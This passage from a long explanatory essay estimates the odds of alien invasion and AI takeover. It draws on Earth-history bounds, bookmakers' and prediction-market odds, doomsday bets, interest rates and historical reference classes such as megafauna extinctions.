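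An earlier meeting is possible but unlikely. In two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues worked out in detail, the chance of a meeting reaches 1% after 19 million years and 6 million years, respectively. That averages about 5 and 17 chances in 100 million per century. Both scenarios assume that our descendants are expanding too. If they stayed at home, the wait would be roughly twice as long. A meeting wouldn't necessarily lead to war, since the model allows for peaceful borders.

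The argument for a deadline depends on the hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may not have been any. On their account, complex life, for example, had to wait for the Earth's environment to become suitable, and then evolved without needing much luck. They don't claim to have disproved the hard steps, but if they are right, our early arrival is much less puzzling.

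Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, finds that expansion fills the universe easily even in a model without the hard steps. If civilisations in just one galaxy in a million had ever launched self-copying machines that spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the machines would have taken over half the universe by now. Our presence could mean that such launches are extremely rare, or that we live in one of the remaining gaps. Kipping points out that we may not be able to tell which from our existence alone, because observers like us could only arise in a gap. According to *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), the gap explanation conflicts with the Cosmological Principle, the assumption that our part of the universe is typical.

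### A ceiling from the Earth's history

The survival bound for natural extinction works here too, and it needs no knowledge of aliens. With λ as the yearly rate of takeover and the ratio set at 0.05, for a 95% upper limit, it becomes:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

If T is the Earth's age, 4.5 billion years, the upper limit on the yearly rate λ is about 7 in 10 billion, or 1 in 15 million per century. Any higher rate would have given the Earth less than a 5% chance of reaching the present without a takeover. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

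The bound depends on the assumption that we would know if a takeover had happened. This is reasonable for a permanent occupation or an attack that sterilised the planet, but not for a temporary invasion. Vidal and colleagues report that we would probably never find traces of a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. For a temporary invasion, T is therefore closer to 4 million years, and the bound rises to about 1 in 13,000 a century.

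The other large assumption is that the rate has been constant. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, the danger grows as the universe ages. With their middle estimate of six steps, today's rate would be two to three times the average since the Earth formed, which modestly raises the limit to between 15 and 20 in 100 million a century. The limit would not hold at all if something had recently made the Earth a target.

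Observer selection, or the anthropic shadow, is a problem here too. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid it when estimating the risk from a list of cosmic dangers that included a "hostile space-colonizing robot race". They reasoned that if such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. Because the Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they derived an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of one sterilisation per 2.5 billion years, or a chance of 4 in 100 million per century.

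The physicist Adrian Kent rejected this derivation in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* because a planet can't suffer most of these catastrophes before it exists. Hostile robots would presumably attack planets that had already formed, rather than wait aeons for new ones to form. A planet's chance of surviving its first 4.5 billion years is then the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer anything about the rate from the Earth's late formation. Kent seems right about invaders, so the simple 3/T bound is still subject to the selection problem.

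### Could we attract an invasion?

Radio is one recent change that might have made the Earth a target. Our transmissions have leaked into space since about the 1940s, and a few astronomers have sent deliberate messages to other stars. Vidal and colleagues note that no policy limits this.

Defenders of sending messages to aliens argue that it adds no danger. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak argue that any aliens with somewhat better technology than ours could already pick up the signals we leak. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) cites a similar argument, that aliens could detect life here from the sunlight the Earth reflects. By contrast, *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) quotes John Gertz calling messaging "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical".

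Much of this disagreement is about whether sending messages makes us easier to find, and it probably does. Spahn and Teufl think our radio leakage is detectable from a few light years away at best. Sandberg and colleagues cite a figure of about 60 light years, but they put the range of a powerful directed message, such as the 1974 Arecibo message, at between 100 and 4,800 light years. Being easier to find matters only if someone is there and hostile, and *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) suggests that whether this is so may be undecidable. A moratorium on messages, one of the policies it discusses, is based on assuming the worst about any listeners.

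The speed of light limits the risk for the next hundred years. Aliens can't respond to a message until it reaches them, and nothing they send back can travel faster than light. Unless alien probes are already waiting nearby, a message sent today could bring an invasion within a century only from stars less than 50 light years away. There are about 2,100 such stars at the stellar density Spahn and Teufl use, out of some 300 billion in the galaxy.

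## Why are bookmakers' odds on the end of the world weak evidence?

In the 1990s the British bookmaker William Hill also quoted odds of 500,000-1 against aliens conquering the world before 2097, according to The Independent's *What's Going to Get You First?*. A bookmaker loses nothing by mispricing the end of the world. Such odds can still look more solid than a researcher's hunch, because bookmakers do lose money when they misprice ordinary events such as horse races.

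### Turning odds into probabilities

British bookmakers traditionally use fractional odds. At 500-1, a winning bet of £1 earns £500, and the bettor also gets the £1 back. Australian bookmakers use decimal odds, which give the total returned for each dollar staked, so 500-1 becomes $501. The *implied probability* is the chance at which a bet at the quoted odds would break even. For decimal odds D it is

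implied probability = 1 / D

A payout of $501 on a $1 bet implies a probability of 1/501, or 0.2%, because someone who placed 501 such bets and won once would get back exactly what she had staked.

Bookmakers need a profit, so they pay a little less than fair odds. On a coin toss, a bookmaker might return $1.90 for a winning $1 bet on either side, instead of $2. Each price implies a probability of 52.6%, and the two add up to 105.3%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's *margin*. Dividing each probability by the total removes the margin and gives 50% for each side, which is right for a coin because both sides carry an equal share of the margin.

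In late 2012, the Australian bookmaker Sportsbet took bets on a popular belief that the Maya calendar foretold the end of the world on 21 December. Scoop's *Punter Bets $150 That the World Will End* lists prices of $501 for the world ending and $1.001 for it surviving. The implied probabilities are 0.2% and 99.9%, which add up to 100.1%. The usual correction, dividing each by the total, barely changes them, so the odds still imply a 1 in 500 chance that the world would end that day.

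The correction fails because bookmakers don't add the margin equally to both sides. Data Golf, a golf and betting analysis site, points out that a bookmaker can add very little margin to an outcome with a true probability above 99%, because the price would soon imply a probability of more than 100%. Any large margin must therefore go on the other outcome. If the true chance of the world ending that day was one in a billion, survival was slightly underpriced at 99.9%, and almost all of the 0.2% implied chance of the world ending was overpricing.

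A month earlier Sportsbet had offered $1.01 on survival, which implies a 99% chance. Scoop records no change in the price on the world ending, so the two implied probabilities would have added up to only 99.2%. A customer who bet $1,000 on survival would have made $10 in a month at no real risk. A bookmaker can afford such a mistake only when hardly anyone is betting seriously.

Sportsbet also took bets on how the world would end that day. An incurable virus was the favourite at $21 (4.8%), followed by an asteroid at $51 (2%), an alien invasion at $501 (0.2%) and zombies, which attracted the most bets, at $1,001 (0.1%). The 11 causes on the list add up to about 16.5%, over 80 times the implied probability that the world would end at all. Even if Sportsbet meant these as the odds of each cause *given* that the world ended, they should have added up to at least 100%, assuming that the list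 covered every cause.

### Lists that disagree

Lists that put bookmakers' odds beside scientific estimates are widely copied. News & Review's *Armageddon unfiltered* credits its odds to sources including William Hill and the US Geological Survey, which monitors volcanoes. It gives odds of 1,000-1 for war, 25,000-1 for famine, 50,000-1 for an asteroid, 500,000-1 for alien life forms and 750,000-1 for an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano.

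The list gives no time period for any of these. This matters most for Yellowstone, because that figure presumably comes from the geologists, who usually state risk per year. If so, the chance over a century is about 1 in 7,500. If the asteroid odds are a bookmaker's odds for a century, the eruption is nearly seven times more likely than the asteroid, though the list makes it look 15 times less likely. The Yellowstone figure also seems to be the chance of an eruption, which is much higher than the chance of an eruption that ends the world.

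The London Economic published a similar list after searching "the bookmakers and the web". Its asteroid odds of 250,000-1 restate an estimate that an object half a mile wide strikes about once in 250,000 years, and are not a bookmaker's price. It gives odds of 100-1 on an alien attack and reports that the bookmaker Ladbrokes cut its price to that level in 2014. It lists man-made climate change at 5-4, which implies a probability of 44%, but doesn't define the outcome.

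| Threat | William Hill, before 2097 | News & Review, no period | The London Economic, no period | Sportsbet, one day in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 500-1 | 1,000-1 | 50-1 | – |
| Disease | 5,000-1 | – | 250-1 | 20-1 |
| Asteroid or other collision | 10,000-1 | 50,000-1 | 250,000-1 | 50-1 |
| Aliens | 500,000-1 | 500,000-1 | 100-1 | 500-1 |
| Robots | – | – | 2,000-1 | – |

Two published lists of odds differ by a factor of 5,000 on aliens. William Hill's list for The Independent puts a collision at 50 times as likely as an alien conquest, while The London Economic's puts an alien attack at about 2,500 times as likely as an asteroid. William Hill's odds also imply much higher risks than the physical evidence does. Its 10,000-1 against a cosmic collision wiping out life on Earth implies a risk about 100 times the chance that an asteroid the size of the dinosaur-killer hits in a century.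 Its odds on aliens imply a risk about 30 times the upper limit for a permanent takeover inferred from the Earth's history, which is 1 in 15 million.

No named bookmaker appears to have published odds on an AI takeover. The closest is The London Economic's 2,000-1 that "robots destroy mankind", which implies a 0.05% chance. The entry sits under a joke about *The Terminator* and gives no bookmaker or time period, so it is a novelty rather than a betting-market estimate of AI risk. William Hill's list in The Independent covered 11 ways the world could end, from anarchy to over-population, but didn't include machines.

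### A bet that can't pay

William Hill told The Independent that it doesn't normally take bets on the end of the world, because nobody would be left to collect or pay the winnings. It drew up its prices for the article and allowed for up to 1,000 survivors worldwide, any of whom could claim by proving they had placed a winning bet.

If a bookmaker offers 500-1 on a horse with a one in ten chance of winning, people who know the horse will bet heavily, and the bookmaker has to cut the odds or go broke. The odds end up near the informed bettors' estimate because those bettors can profit from the bookmaker's mistakes. Nobody can profit this way by betting on the end of the world, because the bookmaker keeps the stake if the world survives and pays nobody if it doesn't. The bookmaker makes the same profit from a £10 bet at 5-1 as from one at 5,000,000-1, so there is no financial pressure to move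 the odds towards the true chance.

Bettors have no reason to correct the odds either. Someone who thinks the world has a 10% chance of ending, and that she has a 1% chance of collecting if it does, has a 0.1% chance of being paid, so she should refuse anything shorter than about 1,000-1. Someone who puts the end of the world at 0.1% and is certain of being paid should refuse the same odds. Even a rational price would therefore reflect only the chance of the event multiplied by the chance of collecting. As the chance of collecting falls to zero, the price stops carrying information about the event.

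People bet very little money on the end of the world. The largest such bet Sportsbet took was $150. It would nominally have paid out $75,150, and the company's spokesman joked that if one person was left there, they would do their best to pay. Sportsbet got a news story out of the market. Bookmakers quote odds on zombies for publicity, and funny odds attract more of it than accurate ones.

Bettors could still collect after some events that sound like doomsday, such as the discovery of aliens, but fair odds on these could ruin a bookmaker. If an event has a 1 in 15 million chance, a £10 bet at fair odds could cost the bookmaker £150 million. Offering 500-1 limits the loss to £5,000. So the odds on very unlikely events tend to stop at a few hundred or a few thousand to one, however small the true chance is. The 0.2% probability implied by 500-1 odds may only reflect how much the bookmaker was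 willing to lose.

### Longshots are overpriced even when they pay

Long odds mislead even in ordinary betting, where winners get their money. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers all 6.4 million horse starts in American races between 1992 and 2001. People who bet on the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of their stakes. Those who bet at random lost 23%, and those who backed horses at 100-1 or longer lost 61%.

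This pattern is called the *favourite-longshot bias*. Odds of exactly 100-1 imply that a horse has a 1 in 101 chance of winning. But if people who back such horses get back, on average, only 39 cents for each dollar they bet, the true chance is 0.39/101, or about 1 in 260. The implied probability is then about 2.6 times too high.

There are two main explanations for why bettors accept worse returns on longshots: they may enjoy risk, or they may misjudge small probabilities. Both explanations fit the data on simple bets, so Snowberg and Wolfers looked at combined bets, such as picking the first two horses in the right order. The two explanations predict different prices for these bets, and misjudgement fitted the actual prices better. Psychologists have found that people are poor at telling small probabilities from tiny ones and tend to price both alike. This would distort doomsday odds far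 more than racing odds, because the question there is whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Data Golf disputes the word "bias", arguing that returns are inevitably lower at long odds because of where a bookmaker can put its margin. That explains Sportsbet's 0.2% well, but it can't fully explain the pattern, which appears at American racetracks as well as among British bookmakers. The racetracks pool the stakes and share them among the winners, so bettors set the odds themselves.

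We can't use any of this to correct doomsday odds, because the racing data become sparse at around 200-1 and nobody can measure the returns on bets at 500,000-1 on an event that has never happened.

### Do prediction markets do better?

A *prediction market* is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A $1 contract trading at 10 cents implies a 10% chance. Traders bet against one another instead of a bookmaker, so no company sets the price for publicity, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it.

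The prices are informative for ordinary events. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied over 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, and found that prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But it found a favourite-longshot bias here too. Contracts under 10 cents won far too rarely for buyers to break even, and the paper describes the average losses as very large. Almost any price on an AI catastrophe in the next few years would fall in that range.

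The bias holds only on average, and a low-priced contract can also be underpriced. Asterisk (2026) gives the example of a 2021 Kalshi market on whether Germany would pass 35,000 Covid cases in the last week of December. The market stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant struck, and Germany did pass 35,000. Kalshi's Covid markets averaged only $8,000 in trading each, which is too little to be credible, according to Asterisk.

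Extinction markets have the same problem as bookmakers, because nobody would be left to collect on a winning contract. They also tie up money for years, which discourages people who think the risk is low from betting. Suppose a contract on human extinction by the start of 2040 trades at 20 cents, and you're sure that's far too high. You can buy the opposite contract for 80 cents and collect $1 13 years later. That is a return of 1.7% a year, which is worse than almost any ordinary investment unless the exchange pays interest on your money. Neither side has much financial reason to trade, so a price can stay badly wrong indefinitely.

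A pseudonymous LessWrong forum writer, Scrooge McDuck, makes both points about Manifold, a site where people bet play money called mana. He says its extinction markets work more like opinion polls. Kendiukhov's post *AI Doom Markets* advertises several of these markets, and one reader of the post calls them "mana-weighted polls" for the same reason. One market it links to, *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, can't be settled until everyone is dead and has had nine traders.

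Markets on smaller disasters could at least be settled, but few people trade them. On Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, eight traders put the chance of this happening before 2040 at 15%. On Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, nine traders put it at 18%. A disaster that kills ten times as many people should normally be much less likely, although the definitions differ and the second market also counts AI that is merely reckless. In a busy market, traders would profit from this mismatch until their bets removed it.

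Metaculus, a forecasting site, does without money altogether. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, asked about extinction as the main forecasting tournament defines it. In October 2025 the answer stood at 2%, from 76 forecasters. This may be a better number than Manifold's because more people contributed, but it's a poll all the same, and its scheduled resolution date is July 2100. (There are ways to pay forecasters for questions that won't resolve for decades, and some studies have used them.)

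Large real-money exchanges could offer a serious market on smaller AI disasters, but so far they have shown little interest. Asterisk found that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is on sport, and that over 80% on its rival Polymarket is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. The two had a few dozen AI markets with $25 million in trading, mostly about which company would have the best model on a given date.

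Traders do want to bet on some catastrophes. In 2026 Polymarket opened a market on whether someone would detonate a nuclear weapon by various dates. It drew close to a million dollars in a few hours before Polymarket took it down and removed it from the site's records, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. Most people would survive a single detonation, so winners could collect, unlike in a bet on the end of the world. People objected instead that betting on mass death is ghoulish, and some also worry that such bets could give someone a reason to cause the disaster. In the comments on Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, one reader feared that a large enough prize would tempt somebody to do something horrible. Another replied that anyone can already bet on oil prices and blow up a pipeline, and that terrorists haven't taken to funding themselves this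 way.

Fox also describes the economist Robin Hanson's idea for an apocalypse bet that could pay out, a market in tickets to a survival shelter. A ticket is most valuable if the disaster happens, so its price should rise with the risk. As Fox notes, this works only if a shelter would help, ticket holders have time to reach it, and the people at the door still honour tickets. The idea might suit a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, but it's hard to see it working for a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone.

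### Paying the pessimist first

A simpler way around the payment failure is for the person who expects the world to survive to pay the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and pays back more if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". So this is a bet on extinction, and Caplan would win even after an AI takeover if some people survived.

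The bet can be turned into a probability. Let q be the chance that AI ends the world in time, r the yearly real interest rate (interest after inflation) that Caplan could safely earn elsewhere, and n the number of years. Invested elsewhere, his $100 would grow to 100 × (1 + r)^n. The bet gives him $200 with probability 1 − q. The two are equal when

q = 1 − (1 + r)^n / 2

Over 13 years at a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129, so Caplan breaks even if the probability that the world ends is 1 − 1.29/2, or about 35%. At 5% it grows to $189, and the break-even probability falls to about 6%. At 5.5% the $100 doubles, and Caplan would gain nothing from the bet even if he were certain the world would survive. He says he sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

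Caplan's willingness to bet therefore shows that he put q below 35% if he expected to earn 2%, or below 6% if he expected 5%. That limit depends heavily on an interest rate that has nothing to do with AI. The bet also gives only an upper limit on q. Caplan calls the worry "fanciful", and someone with a q of one in a million would have accepted the same terms.

He also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay. If there's a 20% chance that Yudkowsky won't, even if the world survives, the break-even probability at 2% drops from 35% to 19%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Sumner's own answer was that the bet was valuable because it put two well-known people's predictions on record.

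Yudkowsky's side of the bet is weak evidence for a lower limit on q. A borrower on these terms ought to think that doom is fairly likely, but Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had suggested the bet half as a joke. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world surviving. He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

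Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for halting AI development, has bet more. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn will repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo reckoned that he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so he would break even if the combined chance of doom and default was 40%. He estimated the extinction risk at one in ten million a year.

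Colbourn told commenters that he put the chance of getting through the next five years at about 50%. If he meant it, the bet was roughly fair by that estimate. But one commenter pointed out that he could do better with an ordinary loan, repaying perhaps €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he has no stable income, and that his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he takes the risk. People who bet to send a message will accept bad odds, because worse odds send a stronger message, so we can't infer his probability from the odds he accepted.

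The discussion also raised a repayment problem that affects every bet of this kind. Grilo needs to know that Colbourn will have the money in 2028. If Colbourn sets aside €20,000 as security, he ties up more than he received and gains nothing to spend before the world ends. If he doesn't, the more certain he is of doom, the less reason he has to save for repayment. Some readers offered Colbourn the same bet if he secured it against a house, but he had heard that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

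In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a new bet with Greg Colburn, apparently the same man under a different spelling. Caplan has paid him $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. That is under four years away, so the bet breaks even if the probability of the world ending by then is about 46% at a 2% real interest rate, or 40% at 5%. Colburn is in effect borrowing at over 19% a year. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks pessimists would do so if they took their own view seriously.

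### Reading the risk from interest rates

If enough people behaved as Caplan says they should, borrowing would become more expensive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this as a test. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have no reason to save for then. Neither do people who expect AI to make them very rich, since an extra dollar will hardly matter to them. Both groups save less and try to borrow more, which raises real interest rates. The bond market is among the largest in the world, and unlike a doomsday market it pays out every day.

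In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + p + γg

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. g is the growth rate of people's spending, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 1.5% and γ at 1, the rate is 2.5%. If growth rose to 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, the rate would rise to 31%.

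When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In support, their paper shows that higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, though they acknowledge that the data points aren't independent.

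However, the formula gives only a crude measure of extinction risk. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. If every investor on Earth agreed with him, p would rise by one percentage point and so would the interest rate. If investors with a tenth of the world's wealth agreed with him, the effect might be about a tenth of a point, and ordinary economic news moves rates by more than that. Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't think extinction is both close and nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 1% a year.

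It's also unclear who would correct interest rates if they were wrong. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argued that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Someone convinced that the risk was high could spend more, but even a billionaire can't spend enough to move the world's interest rates. Betting that rates will rise pays only if millions of other people become convinced too, and early enough to leave time to enjoy the winnings, which is a milder form of the doomsday bookmaker's problem. On this view, interest rates reflect the opinions of ordinary savers much more than those of the best-informed investors.

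Economists disagree about whether AI would push interest rates up. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker, 2025) argues that growth also brings better things to buy, so people may want to save more for them, which would lower rates. In a model by Maresca (2025), households that expect transformative AI compete to build up wealth before it arrives, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In a second Maresca model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans drops to near zero. These disagreements are about AI that makes the world richer. In the simple formula, a chance of extinction still pushes rates up, but if growth can move rates either way, it could hide the smaller effect of extinction risk.

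Even a clear rise in interest rates wouldn't show whether investors expected extinction or an end to scarcity. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls these outcomes "doom" and "bliss", and in its model they have identical effects on prices because savings are useless in both.

Andrews and Farboodi also looked at yields on American government bonds around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by over 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. If the whole fall came from changed beliefs about doom and bliss, the average release lowered the combined yearly probability that investors gave them by about 0.13 percentage points. Fifteen such cuts add up to about 2 points, so investors would have had to start 2023 believing that the yearly chance of doom or bliss was at least about 2%. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge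 that investors may instead have lowered their forecasts of economic growth. Other news in the same weeks could also have moved yields, and the statistical significance of the result depends on assuming that the release dates were as good as random.

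## Which past events could supply a base rate for AI takeover?

Market prices provide little information about the chance of an AI takeover, so some forecasters look to history for a base rate. Starting from a base rate is called taking the *outside view*, as opposed to the *inside view*, in which forecasters reason from the details of the case itself. Counting past events is fairly easy once a forecaster has chosen a reference class, but the estimate can range from below 0.1% to above 50% depending on the class chosen.

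### Why forecasters start from a base rate

In a 2019 forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies, forecasters estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile that summer. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) compares two of their answers. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. A forecaster can get a rough probability from the date of the last launch, but could use Kim's state of mind to justify almost any number.

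There is decent evidence that base rates help on questions like this. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report four years of experiments by the Good Judgment Project, which assigned volunteers at random to a short course in probabilistic reasoning or to no training. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6–11%. In the last year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which parts of it they had used. When they ticked "comparison classes", another name for reference classes, their average Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all the forecasts they categorised. (Lower is better.)

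The random assignment tested the whole course, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. The boxes forecasters ticked are even weaker evidence. Those who ticked "post-mortem analysis" had by far the worst scores, at 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something badly wrong. Karvetski and colleagues add that people are unreliable at reporting how they reached a judgement. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations, and found that the most accurate forecasters used them more often.

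Good forecasters use more than base rates. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in a recent tournament, told RAND in *Forecasting Best Practices* that he starts with a base rate from historical data and then builds quantitative models. Karvetski and colleagues accept that a shrewd judgement about an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison with past cases. Their questions ran for a few weeks to a little over a year, and most were about politics, where there are many past elections, launches and resignations to count. None of this shows which cases to count when an event has no close precedent.

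### Freitas-Groff's priors

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. He wanted *priors*, the probabilities a person might start from before considering any particular argument about AI. He believed nobody had collected such reference classes before, and the paper won a second prize of $37,500 in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

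He asks how often similar events in history caused an extinction, and what share of the available resources the newcomer ended up controlling. The table gives his weighted averages over 50 years.

| Reference class | What he counts | Extinction | Share controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Animals that died out after humans arrived; land and other resources humans use | 6.7% | 6.0% |
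| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and others | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% |
| Past inventions | Threatening ones that killed everyone; major ones that transformed the world | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded accidents; work that machines could take over | 0.07% | 31% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |

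Together, these give a prior for extinction of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. For AI control of the resources humans now have, the range is 5–60%, with averages from 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff describes the extinction figure as the risk by 2070, but most of the estimates behind it cover the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives. Those estimates assume that it does arrive, so someone who doubts that it will come soon would put the risk by 2070 lower.

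The 0.03% and 4% figures differ by a factor of more than 100 only because they average the same estimates in different ways. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is about 4%, because a few high estimates dominate it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates (as odds) instead of adding them, is about 0.03%, because a few tiny estimates pull it down. The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the reference classes is right but doesn't know which, while the geometric mean suits someone who treats them all as noisy measurements of one number.

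Freitas-Groff was surprised that control came out so much more likely than extinction, and he gives three reasons for the difference. AI already looks capable of running much of the economy. Our best examples of powerful intelligence, humans and their organisations, have taken over a huge share of the world's resources. And several inventions have transformed the world, but none has wiped out humanity.

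However, his "control" is much broader than AI takeover. One of his measures for governments is the share of people who are citizens of a state, which is 99.9%, but few citizens would say that their government has taken over the world against their wishes. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he explains that 5–60% is his estimate of how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, and people could still be directing those systems. He also roughly guesses there that AI will erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future, which he takes as a midpoint between his figures for extinction and control.

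The 31% in the table also seems to be a mistake. It is supposed to be a weighted average of seven forecasts of how much of the economy AI will run within 50 years, but all seven are between 52% and 69%. Correcting it would widen the gap between the figures for control and extinction.

Freitas-Groff calls the work "a rough, non-academic exercise" and invites readers to change his weights, which he chose largely by intuition. He gives the most weight to newly intelligent species, followed by known extinction threats. He has little faith in the extinction figure from AI accidents, because so few accidents have killed anyone and none of the curves he fitted to the data passed a statistical test. The figure from product defects is hardly more reliable, because it depends on which kind of failure corresponds to the end of humanity. Over 58% of car models have a recall within 50 years, but he estimates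 that the chance of dying from a defect in a given car is about 1 in 27 million. He says his final estimates are higher than these priors.

### Animals that met humans

Many people first consider how less intelligent species have fared alongside humans. Gorillas depend on human goodwill because we are cleverer than they are, so humans might come to depend on the goodwill of cleverer machines. Freitas-Groff estimates the risk using the *megafauna*, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths. About half of megafauna species, and 67% of genera (groups of closely related species), died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE as humans spread around the world. He finds no other reference class that implies such a high risk of extinction.

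Humans are unusual among the eight living species of great ape, though. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never wiped out anything. If the class is "arrival of a great ape", he divides the 50% by eight and gets about 6%. If it is "arrival of a primate", he divides by 450 and gets 0.1%. All three estimates use the same extinctions and differ only in the choice of class. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. But humans are the most intelligent species in the class, so they may be the best guide to what something more intelligent would do.

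The base rate also depends on which species we count. If we count all mammals rather than just big ones, the projected loss over the next century is 16%. A commenter suggested counting our closest relatives, the other human species, because they competed with us for food and territory, much as AI might compete with us for resources. Freitas-Groff had already looked into this and found that *Homo sapiens* perhaps caused the extinction of one of about 18 such species, the Neanderthals, which would give a rate of about 6%. A changing climate seems to explain most of the other extinctions, and some of the species interbred with us. He thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

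The speed of humans' arrival seems to have affected how much of the megafauna died out. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% disappeared, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. This gives some support to the view that a sudden jump in AI ability would be more dangerous than gradual progress.

The comparison is weakest on time and design. The megafauna took thousands of years to disappear, so Freitas-Groff had to convert that timescale into one for AI. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI will do as much computing in its first 50 years as humans had done by the time of the extinctions. The other half goes to the assumption that AI will move no faster than a biological species, in which case the 50-year risk is roughly zero. Humans also build and test AI and decide whether to release it, while the megafauna had no such control over humans.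 That could make the risk lower than the animal record implies, although an AI that can redesign itself could make it higher.

### Societies that met better-armed ones

Societies with better weapons or organisation have often met weaker ones. Spain and its local allies overthrew the Aztec empire within a few years of the Spanish landing in Mexico. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but Japan kept its independence. A count of such cases would probably show that the weaker side often lost control of its future but seldom died out completely, which would give a high base rate for takeover and a low one for extinction.

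Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples as a base rate and mentions a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out. He left it out because many of the losses in such figures come from absorption into a larger society rather than death. That is a better reason to exclude it from an estimate of extinction than from one of takeover, since a people can lose control of its future by being absorbed.

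The stronger side in these cases was always human. Conquerors wanted labour, taxes and converts, and they could marry into the population, which gave them reasons to keep people alive that an AI might not have. But diseases they brought by accident caused many of the deaths, and an AI would not carry those. The weaker society also had no say in what the newcomers were like, whereas AI companies have some control over what their systems are like, though their methods are imperfect.

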